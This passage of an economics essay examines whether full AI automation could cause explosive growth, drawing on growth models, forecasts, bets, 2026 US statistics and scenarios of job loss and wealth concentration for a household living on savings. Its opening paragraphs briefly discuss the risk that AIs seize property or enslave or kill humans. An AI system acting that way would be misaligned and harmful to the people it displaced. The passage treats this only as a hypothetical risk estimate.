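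Filan's other main objection is that people already treat less intelligent creatures very badly, for example by killing pigs, without worrying that this will encourage AIs to kill us. Assadi replies that we cannot make a deal with a pig, and that few people have had reason to expect more powerful beings to exist after them, whereas every AI will. Assadi also gives the example of Amazon and someone selling ice cream on a beach. The seller may not understand how Amazon works and could never defeat it, yet Amazon does not take the ice cream. This example assumes a government that would punish Amazon for taking it, so it is weaker evidence about a world in which AIs control the government.

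On AXRP, Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. The chance that a particular household loses its savings must be higher, because Assadi also expects some people to keep losing their property in wars and revolutions.

The harm from a partial loss would depend on when it happened. If the household lost half its savings in the first years without wages, it would probably never recover. If it lost half once its wealth was doubling every year and far exceeded its spending, it would recover in about a year.

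## Evidence on how fast output can grow

Growth models give anything from 2.5 percent growth a year to infinite output, depending on their inputs. No economy has ever been fully automated, so all the evidence on which inputs to use is indirect.

### Ten thousand years of world output

In 2020 David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. A hyperbola fits them very well and an exponential curve fits them badly, because the earliest doublings took thousands of years and the latest took 19. He added random shocks, to allow for events like the Black Death, and calculated when output would become infinite if the pattern continued from 2019. The median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. He takes this as a sign that growth is unstable and could speed up sharply or collapse, and doesn't expect output to become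 infinite.

The oldest figures are little better than guesses. Roodman quotes a line from a standard source of population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The output figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 per person a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so for most of the period the curve mainly reflects population.

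A similar curve has already failed to predict population growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and predicted, tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

World output is also falling behind Roodman's curve, which rises from about $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, an average of 11 percent a year. If output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 2019, it would now have to grow by nearly 17 percent a year to catch up by 2037. Roodman had already noticed part of the problem when he fitted the model only to data before a given date and used it to predict the next figure. Growth was much faster than predicted in the 19th century and slower than predicted after 1990.

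Davidson argues in a report for Open Philanthropy that the long acceleration in growth ended because people had smaller families. If so, the historical record is evidence that growth speeds up when output can increase the number of workers and inventors. It isn't evidence that AI will be able to do enough of their work, and it doesn't rule out a crash. When Roodman added exhaustible natural resources to his model, output in the simulation exploded and then collapsed.

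### How fast factories could build factories

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how quickly today's industries could reproduce themselves if they had all the labour they needed. It uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from every other, such as the value of the steel used to make a dollar's worth of cars. It also includes the buildings and equipment each sector needs and how quickly they wear out.

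Let *x* be the list of what every sector produces in a year. If consumers receive nothing, all of it has one of three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

*Ax* is the materials and parts that production uses up, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gKx* is the new capital needed for every sector to grow at the rate *g*. Only one mix of industries achieves the highest possible *g*, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate.

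Suppose an economy has a single sector, where each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 70 cents of capital, a tenth of which wears out each year. After materials and 7 cents of wear, 43 cents remain for new capital, so *g* is 0.43/0.70, or about 0.61. The essay's figure for American industry as it runs today, but with free labour, is also 0.61. Because new capital starts producing within the year, growth compounds and output rises 84 percent by the year's end.

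The table converts the essay's rates into yearly growth, with doubling times in brackets.

| How hard plants run | Labour is free | With robots, computing, dearer mining and energy, and delays | People also consume part of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 84% (1.1 years) | 57% (1.5 years) | 26% (3.0 years) |
| At full capacity within today's shifts | 116% (0.9 years) | 73% (1.3 years) | 35% (2.3 years) |
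| Around the clock, with normal stoppages | 134% (0.8 years) | 80% (1.2 years) | 38% (2.2 years) |
| Every hour of every week | 297% (0.5 years) | 159% (0.7 years) | 77% (1.2 years) |

According to the essay, robot factories should fall between the last two rows. All but one of the entries exceed the 30 percent that defines explosive growth, even though the calculation assumes no improvement in technology beyond full automation.

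The middle column assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. A robot that worked nearly every hour of the year, at $30 an hour, would do about $260,000 worth of work and pay for itself in six weeks. Today's humanoid robots cost several times as much and can't do most of the work. But the doubling time doesn't depend much on their price. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as assumed, the doubling time in the third row would rise from about 0.9 years to 1.5, before the allowances for mining, energy and delays.

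Energy and construction matter more. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil, so the essay allows for a switch to more expensive energy. It also assumes that buildings take an average of six months to become useful. If they took two years, growth in the third row would fall from 120 percent to about 63 percent, before any of the other allowances.

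These rates are far above the 28 percent that the AK model gave for an economy that reinvests everything at today's ratio of output to capital. The main reason is that an economy built purely for growth puts nothing into homes, shops or restaurants. Machinery rises from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to 20. The American economy would need several years to change that much, according to the essay's sequel. During those years, steel and machine tools could multiply with little change in what a household could buy.

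Chip-making is a disputed part of the calculation. Critics doubt that any amount of money could double the output of advanced chips every year, because the plants are extremely complex and need specialised equipment that takes a long time to deliver. The essay's author replies that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that the industry can make up for long delays by starting to build more capacity earlier.

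The reply works as far as cost is concerned. If chip plants took three years to build while the economy grew by 80 percent a year, chip-makers would have to build today for an economy nearly six times as large. Data centres account for only about 0.5 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, so even a sixfold increase in their cost would be affordable. But this doesn't show that a few suppliers could expand sixfold in three years, and the author hasn't studied the industry in detail. Even the critics think chips are more likely to delay a boom than prevent one.

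The essay concludes that predictions of slow growth are predictions that full automation won't happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". That is mostly right, but growth also depends on how much people choose to reinvest. The right-hand column is based on people reinvesting 50 to 60 percent of output after replacing worn-out capital. If they reinvested only a quarter, an economy running around the clock would grow by about 16 percent a year instead of 38.

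### How readily machines have replaced people

If machines can't do all the work, growth depends on how easily they can replace people, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, which makes machines and people complements.

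The limit on output varies widely across that range. Suppose that capital receives 40 percent of income and becomes unlimited, while the number of workers stays the same. Under the weak-link formula, output becomes (1/0.6) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) times as large. With an elasticity σ of 0.45, output rises by only about half. With 0.87, it rises thirtyfold, which is nearly five doublings. The evidence counts against endless growth from ordinary machines alone, but we can't tell from it whether the limit is near or far.

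One reason to doubt that past elasticities will hold for AI is that they come from fairly small changes in prices. Economists can see how firms respond when wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, but nobody has seen how firms would respond if the cost of machine work fell to a thousandth of a wage.

AI may also act more like extra labour than extra capital. A lathe and a machinist are complements because somebody has to operate the lathe. A robot that can operate it replaces the machinist but still needs the lathe. The elasticity of substitution between lathes and their operators could therefore stay at 0.5 and growth could still explode, because factories could build operators as well as lathes.

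Jones and Tonetti's argument still partly holds despite this objection, because their elasticity is between tasks. A robot machinist does nothing to relieve a shortage of nurses. The measured elasticities are a reasonable guide while AI can do only some of the necessary work, but they would be of little use for an economy in which it could do all of it.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than 3 percentage points to annual growth. In the other two, it adds 18 and 30 points.

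Most of the difference comes from how much work each forecast expects AI to take over. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Saving 27 percent of the labour cost on those tasks cuts total labour costs by about 1.2 percent. Since labour is a little over half of total costs, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18 percent a year by assuming full automation within 20 years. In their simulation, wages fall by about 85 percent.

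The twelve low forecasts are not independent of one another. The International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe uses nearly the same three percentages as Acemoglu's. The Penn Wharton Budget Model uses his assumption that firms will automate 23 percent of the tasks that AI can affect, and the European Central Bank uses his method. If firms turn out to automate far more than 23 percent of those tasks, all these forecasts will be too low.

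The highest forecast, growth of 30 percent a year by 2035, comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI under its standard settings. But the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

Debate has done little to narrow the disagreement between the two sides. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent. The organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasons and for predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median had fallen to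 2.5 percent and the experts' was still 25 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their views still didn't converge.

The article's author, a sceptic about explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. A growth model can produce an explosion or business as usual, depending on its assumptions, so people fall back on what they believed before. In Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), Benjamin Moll, the economist who argued with Imas against double-digit growth, suggests that AI insiders who expect explosive growth are extrapolating from their own industry to the whole economy, as German industry insiders did in the 2022 gas crisis. Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than its abilities are growing. Ramp, a company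 that tracks business spending, put the share of businesses paying for AI at 56.1 percent in August 2026, up only 0.4 points in a month.

The two camps agree more about the next few years. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, the median economist and the median employee of an AI company both expected American growth of about 2.5 percent a year by 2030. They also expected AI to advance substantially. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, experts expected growth of only about 4 percent.

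### What they are willing to bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager agreed that August. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that, by the end of 2033, American output per person will not have grown by 15 percent within a single year. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will.

The parties agreed that output must exceed its previous peak by 15 percent, with the peak at least a year earlier. Without this rule, a full recovery from a 15 percent fall in output would count as growth of nearly 18 percent. They also agreed to count only human beings when calculating output per person, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

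At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. People who thought the chance was exactly 20 percent might still prefer Moll's side, because an extra $10,000 in an ordinary economy would probably be worth more to them than an extra $40,000 during a boom. Those who bet on fast growth may therefore think it considerably more likely than 20 percent, or they may want to make a point. With five participants, the bet is better evidence of how serious they are than of how the economy will grow.

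An older wager, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, tests the 30 percent threshold itself. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if, by 2043, either yearly world output or yearly world energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent. The energy condition is useful because output may be hard to measure when AI is producing many things that didn't exist before, whereas energy is easier to count.

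### The American economy in 2026

So far, the official figures show a strong economy but no clear acceleration. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so growth within the quarter was only about 1 percent. Annual rates vary widely from quarter to quarter, and the rate for the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2 percent.

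Output per hour worked is more informative, since it is what AI should raise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that it rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the same quarter, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate, a month earlier, had been 3.6 percent, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) noted. Longer periods look much more ordinary:

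| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to autumn 2026 | 2.4% |

The latest productivity growth figures are well above those of the 2010s but close to the average since 1947. AI can't explain the whole improvement. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* points out that productivity picked up well before most people used AI, and suggests that a shortage of workers led firms to invest in labour-saving machines. Output per hour can also rise without real innovation, according to the newsletter The Overshoot, because workers have more equipment or work harder.

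Building a data centre adds to output, whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision in output partly to spending on AI infrastructure and software. The size of the contribution is disputed, partly because the United States imports so much of the equipment. If a company buys $100 million of foreign chips, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports, so output does not change. Morningstar considers AI a major part of recent growth, while economists at Goldman Sachs have argued that it isn't.

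According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The share would be expected to fall if machines were taking over tasks, but it can also fall for other reasons, such as firms gaining more power to set prices. The bureau also reports that manufacturing productivity has risen by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019 and fell slightly over the latest year. It would have to grow far faster for factories to build more factories at the pace explosive growth requires.

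None of this rules out an explosion that starts slowly. On the smooth hyperbola from the household's calculations, growth rises from 2.5 percent a year to only 3.3 percent over the first ten years. That 0.8-point rise is smaller than the government's 0.9-point revision to its estimate for a single quarter.

### What would change minds

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that data can already test the assumptions behind the disagreement. Some tests would be more informative than others. For example, another AI success in mathematics should barely change Moll and Imas's views, because they already accept that AI's abilities are exploding.

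Manufacturing productivity would be a better test. If it rose by 10 percent a year for several years, and robot makers used robots for most of their work, sceptics would find it much harder to argue that physical tasks will hold growth back for decades. They would also have reason to reconsider if computing's share of business income, which has fallen since about 2000, began to rise even as computing became cheaper. A lasting rise would suggest that computing had become a substitute for other inputs, although a temporary building boom could also raise the share.

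An explosion would look less likely if AI did nearly all computer-based work by about 2030 and output per hour still grew by 2 or 3 percent a year five years later. That would suggest that the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. An explosion would also look less likely if factories were slow to buy capable robots priced at $30,000, or if chip output barely rose after years of very high prices. If Moll wins the bet in 2034, that will be evidence against an early boom, but hardly against one in the 2040s.

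Even after several years of 5 percent annual growth, the household couldn't tell which side was right. If that growth were a point on the smooth hyperbola, the next doubling would take ten years, and a household that lost its wages then could live on capital of $120,000. It would need about $240,000 if growth stayed at 5 percent for good.

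## The years between lost wages and fast growth

A household's waiting period depends on when its members' jobs disappear and when returns rise across the economy, so it could last a few months or several decades. A household with savings of $300,000 and spending of $40,000 a year is better off than the one in the earlier sums, but its savings would still have to earn more than 13 percent a year after inflation to cover its spending. That is about twice what American capital earns on average today.

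Korinek and colleagues give the most detailed timetable for the next few years. Their model, built for the AI company Anthropic, projects American jobs, pay and output month by month to 2030.

### From tasks to unemployment

In the model, about 62 percent of workers do cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI can take over their tasks but not those of electricians or care assistants, because the model assumes no rapid progress in robots.

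Each scenario starts with assumptions about how much of people's work AI can do, how often firms use it for that work, how much it raises productivity there, how often it works alone and how many new tasks people gain. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all the work that people do, and firms use it for 60 percent of that half, or 30 percent of the total. Where they use it, productivity rises to 2.2 times its old level, a gain of 0.8 in natural logarithms. Labour makes up 60 percent of costs, so productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly

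0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 14%

The exact figure is 13 percent. Output rises by 32 percent because firms also build much more capital to do the tasks people used to do.

Firms then need fewer cognitive workers. If pay fell immediately to the level at which firms would keep everyone, few people would lose their jobs. In the model, pay closes only half of the gap to that level each year, so firms lay people off. Other occupations need more workers, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In the extreme scenario, looking for work in another kind of occupation is only about a quarter as effective as in normal times.

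| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
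| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Real return on capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

The unemployment figures depend heavily on how fast pay adjusts. If pay adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would be under 3 percent, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

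Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which hardly differ before 2028. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing. According to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's guide to the model for general readers, some outside economists who read a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress.

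### Total pay and individual pay

Compared with a future without AI, the economy in the extreme scenario is 32 percent larger, but workers receive 45 percent of its income instead of about 60 percent. Their total income is almost exactly the same, since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. Practically all the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

Total wages can stay the same while some people lose all of theirs. Suppose three workers earn $60,000 each. If one loses their job and the other two get raises to $90,000, the total is still $180,000. Similarly, in the model, the combined pay of cognitive workers is 31 percent lower than it would be without AI, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. Most cognitive workers still have a job, at lower pay, but nearly one in five has no wages.

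The model doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show how long any of them goes without pay, but an accompanying survey gives a rough idea. Korinek and colleagues told 10,980 American adults that finding a job normally takes about three months, and asked how long it would take someone displaced by AI to find one in a new occupation. The median answer was about eight months. The extreme scenario assumes about 13 months on the same scale, which would cost our household some $43,000 of its $300,000, a painful loss but far from ruinous. The model doesn't include a household that never finds work again, mainly because employers in it keep hiring for physical jobs, though capable robots could change that.

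The earlier sums assumed that savings grow as fast as the economy, but in the extreme scenario the economy grows by 15.4 percent while capital earns only 8.3 percent. Owners' total income rises, but it is spread over 56 percent more capital, so each machine earns only about 16 percent more than before, and the owner still has to pay for wear. With no wages, the $300,000 would last about eleven and a half years at an 8.3 percent return, compared with about ten at today's 6.5 percent.

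The true return might be a good deal higher, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them more. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out of the current version and say that it could raise the return substantially. When they assume that firms find it harder to add capital, the return rises to 10.3 percent, but the average wage falls 9 percent below what it would have been without AI. That return is still too low for our household to live on indefinitely.

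### If jobs go before output rises

The wait could be longer if AI replaced people without making the economy much richer. Korinek and colleagues model a case in which AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but does 90 percent of its work without people and creates no new tasks for them. Firms are also slow to add capital. Output in 2030 is 7.2 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group lose an amount equal to 4.3 percent of that no-AI output. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84 percent of the gain in output.

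In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell calls the period between lost wages and fast growth a "pretty narrow window". Trammell expects that if AI can do enough jobs to make mass unemployment a political problem, the economy will also be growing very fast. The exception would be an AI that costs only slightly less than the people it replaces.

All these figures assume that someone buys what the machines produce. In February 2026, Citrini Research and Alap Shah published a speculative essay in which AI damages the economy and the markets (Axios, *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*, 2026). Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* notes that unemployment exceeds 10 percent and consumption falls in this scenario, but that the essay has no explicit economic model.

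Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out what such a model would need. On an imaginary island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Machines then take over both jobs, leaving the workers with no money. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

In the numerical version, workers spend 90 cents of every extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. When workers receive 60 percent of income, people on average spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 of each extra dollar. They also spend a fixed 38, whatever their income. Firms produce only what people buy, so output is

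38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

If AI cuts the labour share to 5 percent, people spend only 0.235 of each extra dollar. Lower prices raise the fixed part a little, to 40, because people eventually have enough of most things. Output falls to

40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

A labour share of 5 percent is far below any in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. But putting their extreme figure of 45 percent into the same formula still gives a fall of 17 percent, unless cheaper goods raise the fixed part of spending above 48.

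The sum leaves out the investment that owners' savings pay for, an objection Albrecht makes to the Citrini essay in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. Technology companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Imas therefore adds investment in a second version. To keep output at 100, firms would have to invest more than half of it, up from 15 percent. If they can't find enough worth building even at the lowest possible interest rate, output falls to about 37.

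The fastest growth requires investing roughly 50 to 60 percent of output, the share that people reinvested in the calculation of how quickly factories could build more factories. Saving that much could therefore cause a slump or fund explosive growth, depending on whether owners see enough profitable things to build. Patel finds it crazy to suppose that investors with AI that can do all human work would not want more data centres to run it on. Imas agrees that the conditions for shrinking output are very unlikely, since people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably step in.

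Trammell also argues that machines productive enough to replace so many workers should either earn high interest or make most goods much cheaper, so that "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people". Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) similarly argues that people could keep spending after losing their jobs because their wealth would buy more. How much savings a household needs depends on the return. Our household could live indefinitely on about $152,000 at 30 percent a year, but would need about $500,000 at the 8.3 percent of the extreme scenario.

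These are good reasons to doubt a permanent collapse, but a household could run out of money in an ordinary recession. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) shows how automation might cause one. Each firm replaces workers to cut its own costs and ignores the customers other firms lose as a result. If the central bank does nothing, sales, investment and employment all fall. It can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, but this may raise inflation at first, and rates may later reach zero, leaving no room for more cuts. Fornaro and Wolf think policy may determine whether automation leads to a slump or a boom.

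### If the young stop saving

Output also falls in *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas summarises, but for the opposite reason. People work when they are young and save for old age, and their savings pay for all the economy's new capital. Some of them write software. When software starts to last longer, programmers at first earn more and save more. But old programs eventually compete with the people who write new ones. For example, once a chess program can beat everyone, nobody needs to hire programmers to improve it. Wages fall, the young save less, and firms can't replace all their worn-out machines. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and later falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level, with capital down 65 percent and wages down 25 percent.

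Owners spend too little in Imas's slump and too much in this one, so an economy is unlikely to suffer both at once. The second slump also takes much longer, because each step in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, and it mainly hurts people who have no capital yet. Sachs argues in *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* that older owners certainly gain, while the young lose wages but earn more on anything they save. Our household already has savings, so it would probably gain.

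In the simulation, better software leaves people permanently better off if the young save a much larger share of their wages. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, also found cases in which a small improvement in robots makes later generations poorer but a large one makes them richer.

### An early fall in share prices

A recession would probably reduce the household's savings and wages at about the same time. In a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens estimates that American share prices would fall by about a quarter if their ratio to profits returned to slightly above its long-run average. If a slump also cut profits by a fifth, share prices would fall by 40 percent in total, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

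If the fall comes just after the wages stop, and savings otherwise only keep pace with inflation, $300,000 shrinks to $180,000, which pays for 4.5 years instead of 7.5.

Suppose a boom begins at the start of year six and savings double every year from then on. Without the fall, the household still has $100,000, and at that rate of return it needs only about $58,000 to live on its capital indefinitely. With the fall, it ran out of money six months before the boom. Nine months of the boom would make up a 40 percent loss, but the household no longer has any shares to benefit from it.

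A boom of 30 percent a year wouldn't be enough even without the fall. The household would need $152,000 when the boom began but would have only $100,000, which would run out about four years later unless growth kept rising. The table shows how soon after wages stop each kind of boom has to begin.

| The household's situation | Money lasts without a boom | 30% growth must begin within | Yearly doubling must begin within |
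|---|---|---|---|
| No fall in shares | 7.5 years | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 40% fall | 4.5 years | 0.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 40% fall, spending cut to $30,000 | 6.0 years | 2.2 years | 4.6 years |
| 40% fall, part-time pay of $16,000 until the boom | 7.5 years | 1.1 years | 5.1 years |
| 40% fall, three years' spending held in cash | 5.7 years | 1.9 years | 4.3 years |
| The same cash, and shares recover after three years | 7.5 years | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |

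Cutting spending makes the savings last longer and lowers what the household needs when the boom comes. If yearly doubling begins at the start of year six, a household hit by the fall can live on its capital for good only if it spends less than about $28,000 a year from the day its wages stop.

Part-time work paying $16,000 a year until the boom would also be just enough, without any cut in spending. Such work might pay well in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, because wages outside cognitive jobs are a third higher there than without AI, but it might be impossible to find in a slump.

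A cash reserve helps most if the market recovers. A household with everything in shares has to sell while prices are low, and to raise each $40,000 it sells shares that were worth about $67,000 before the fall. If prices recover after three years, it has $100,000 left, which lasts until the middle of year six. If it had kept $120,000 in cash and lived on that instead, it would have $180,000 in shares after the recovery, as much as if the market had never fallen.

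If the boom came early, the household would miss part of the gains by holding the reserve, but it would still have $180,000 in shares, more than it needs at 30 percent growth. Inflation is a more immediate danger, especially if Fornaro and Wolf are right about the early years of automation. If inflation exceeded the interest rate on cash by 3 percentage points a year, three years' spending would take about $126,000 instead of $120,000. The extra $6,000 is much less than the $80,000 the household would lose by selling shares before they recover.

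## Whether ordinary assets share in the growth

A household's savings might be in a bank, in shares or in a house, and these would do very differently in a boom. Most of the earlier calculations assumed that savings grow as fast as the economy, but the return on what someone owns can be higher or lower than the growth of output.

In the fully automated economy described earlier, output grows by 18 percent a year and capital returns 28 percent. Someone with $100,000 can spend the $28,000 return every year and still have $100,000. But total wealth keeps growing, so their share of it halves about every four years, and after 20 years it is a twenty-seventh of what it was. To keep their share, they can spend only the return minus the growth rate, or 10 percent of their wealth a year. Owners as a group spend exactly that proportion, so anyone who spends a smaller proportion increases their share.

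A household with $300,000 that spends $40,000 a year spends 13 percent of its wealth in the first year, so its share of total wealth falls at first. But its wealth grows while its spending stays the same, so its share rises from the fourth year.

Returns can also be lower than growth, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. If the economy kept growing at that scenario's 2030 rate of 15.4 percent and capital kept returning 8.3 percent, even an owner who spent nothing would see their wealth halve relative to the size of the economy in 11 years.

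### Why full automation would concentrate wealth

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell wrote with Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth will become ever more concentrated unless wars, taxes or reckless heirs intervene. He argues that this happens because rich people save more than others and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he is wrong about the past but probably right about an automated future.

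In the past, the concentration of wealth limited itself because machines needed people to run them. Suppose owners receive 40 percent of income, the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is 0.5, and owners save enough to double the number of machines. With no extra workers to run them, each machine earns 61 percent less than before. The owners' total income falls by 22 percent, while wages rise by 56 percent. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who own all the oases in a desert. If they all dig new wells, they have more water to sell, but the price may fall so far that they earn less in total.

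Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which also suggests that labour has been the scarce input. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, so inventors would have more reason to improve the robots.

Full automation removes the limit on what owners can earn by adding machines. When machines can do all the work, doubling their number doubles their owners' income, and wages don't rise to offset that gain. People who have spent their capital also have no wages to rebuild it.

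Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give it as 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel suggest it might reach about 0.95, because poorer people own the less promising assets. The highest income figure on record for a country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

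Even that assumes everyone saves the same proportion and earns the same return. If some people save more or earn higher returns, the gap keeps widening. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the most patient among those who were richest when the change came, or among their heirs.

How people invest would matter too, because too much risk can be as bad as too little. Suppose an investment is equally likely to triple in a year or become worthless, for an average gain of 50 percent. Someone who puts everything into it every year will soon have nothing. Someone who puts in half their wealth each year either doubles it or halves it, so it doesn't grow in the long run. Putting in a quarter gives long-run growth of about 6 percent a year, the most this investment can provide. The formula for finding this fraction is called the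 Kelly rule. If everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who follow something like this rule eventually own nearly everything. A household with bills to pay should usually take less risk than the rule suggests, because a few bad years can ruin it.

The same logic applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing machines and know-how that their workers lacked. Once machines don't need workers, that advantage disappears, and a country's income depends largely on the capital it already has. A family with modest savings in a poor country would also be less likely to get help from its government.

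### Houses and shares

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the rest, a small minority owns most shares. This table gives Trammell and Patel's figures for 2023, with an illustration added in the last column.

| American households by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares they own | Average holding, if 100 households owned $10 million of shares in all |
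|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $5.4 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $433,000 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $15,000 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $2,000 |

In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares, even through a fund. A tenfold rise in the value of shares would turn $2,000 into $20,000, which would cover only six months of our household's spending.

Property makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is one of the worst assets to own in an automated boom. It doesn't help anyone make chips, robots or energy, and very rich people won't compete for it as they might for a famous beach. The land under it might become valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the country, but land is usually a small part of the price. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.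 Buyers pay mostly for the building, which wears out, and for being near other people, which is worth less when nobody commutes to a job.

A house still gives its owner a place to live. If a household owns a $300,000 home that would cost $15,000 a year to rent, the home provides a safe return of 5 percent before repairs and property tax, and that return rises if rents do. During the slow years this compares well with a bank account. At a return of 28 percent, though, the same $300,000 would earn $84,000 a year, so the household could pay five times the rent and have money left over. Owning a home is therefore a reasonable investment before explosive growth begins, but a poor way to profit from that growth.

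### Higher returns for large investors

Large investors have advantages that an index fund can't fully copy. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, probably because they could pay for better managers and choose from more investments. Many of the most profitable investments are young companies that grow by taking customers from old ones. While these companies are private, only their founders, early employees and large investors can own them.

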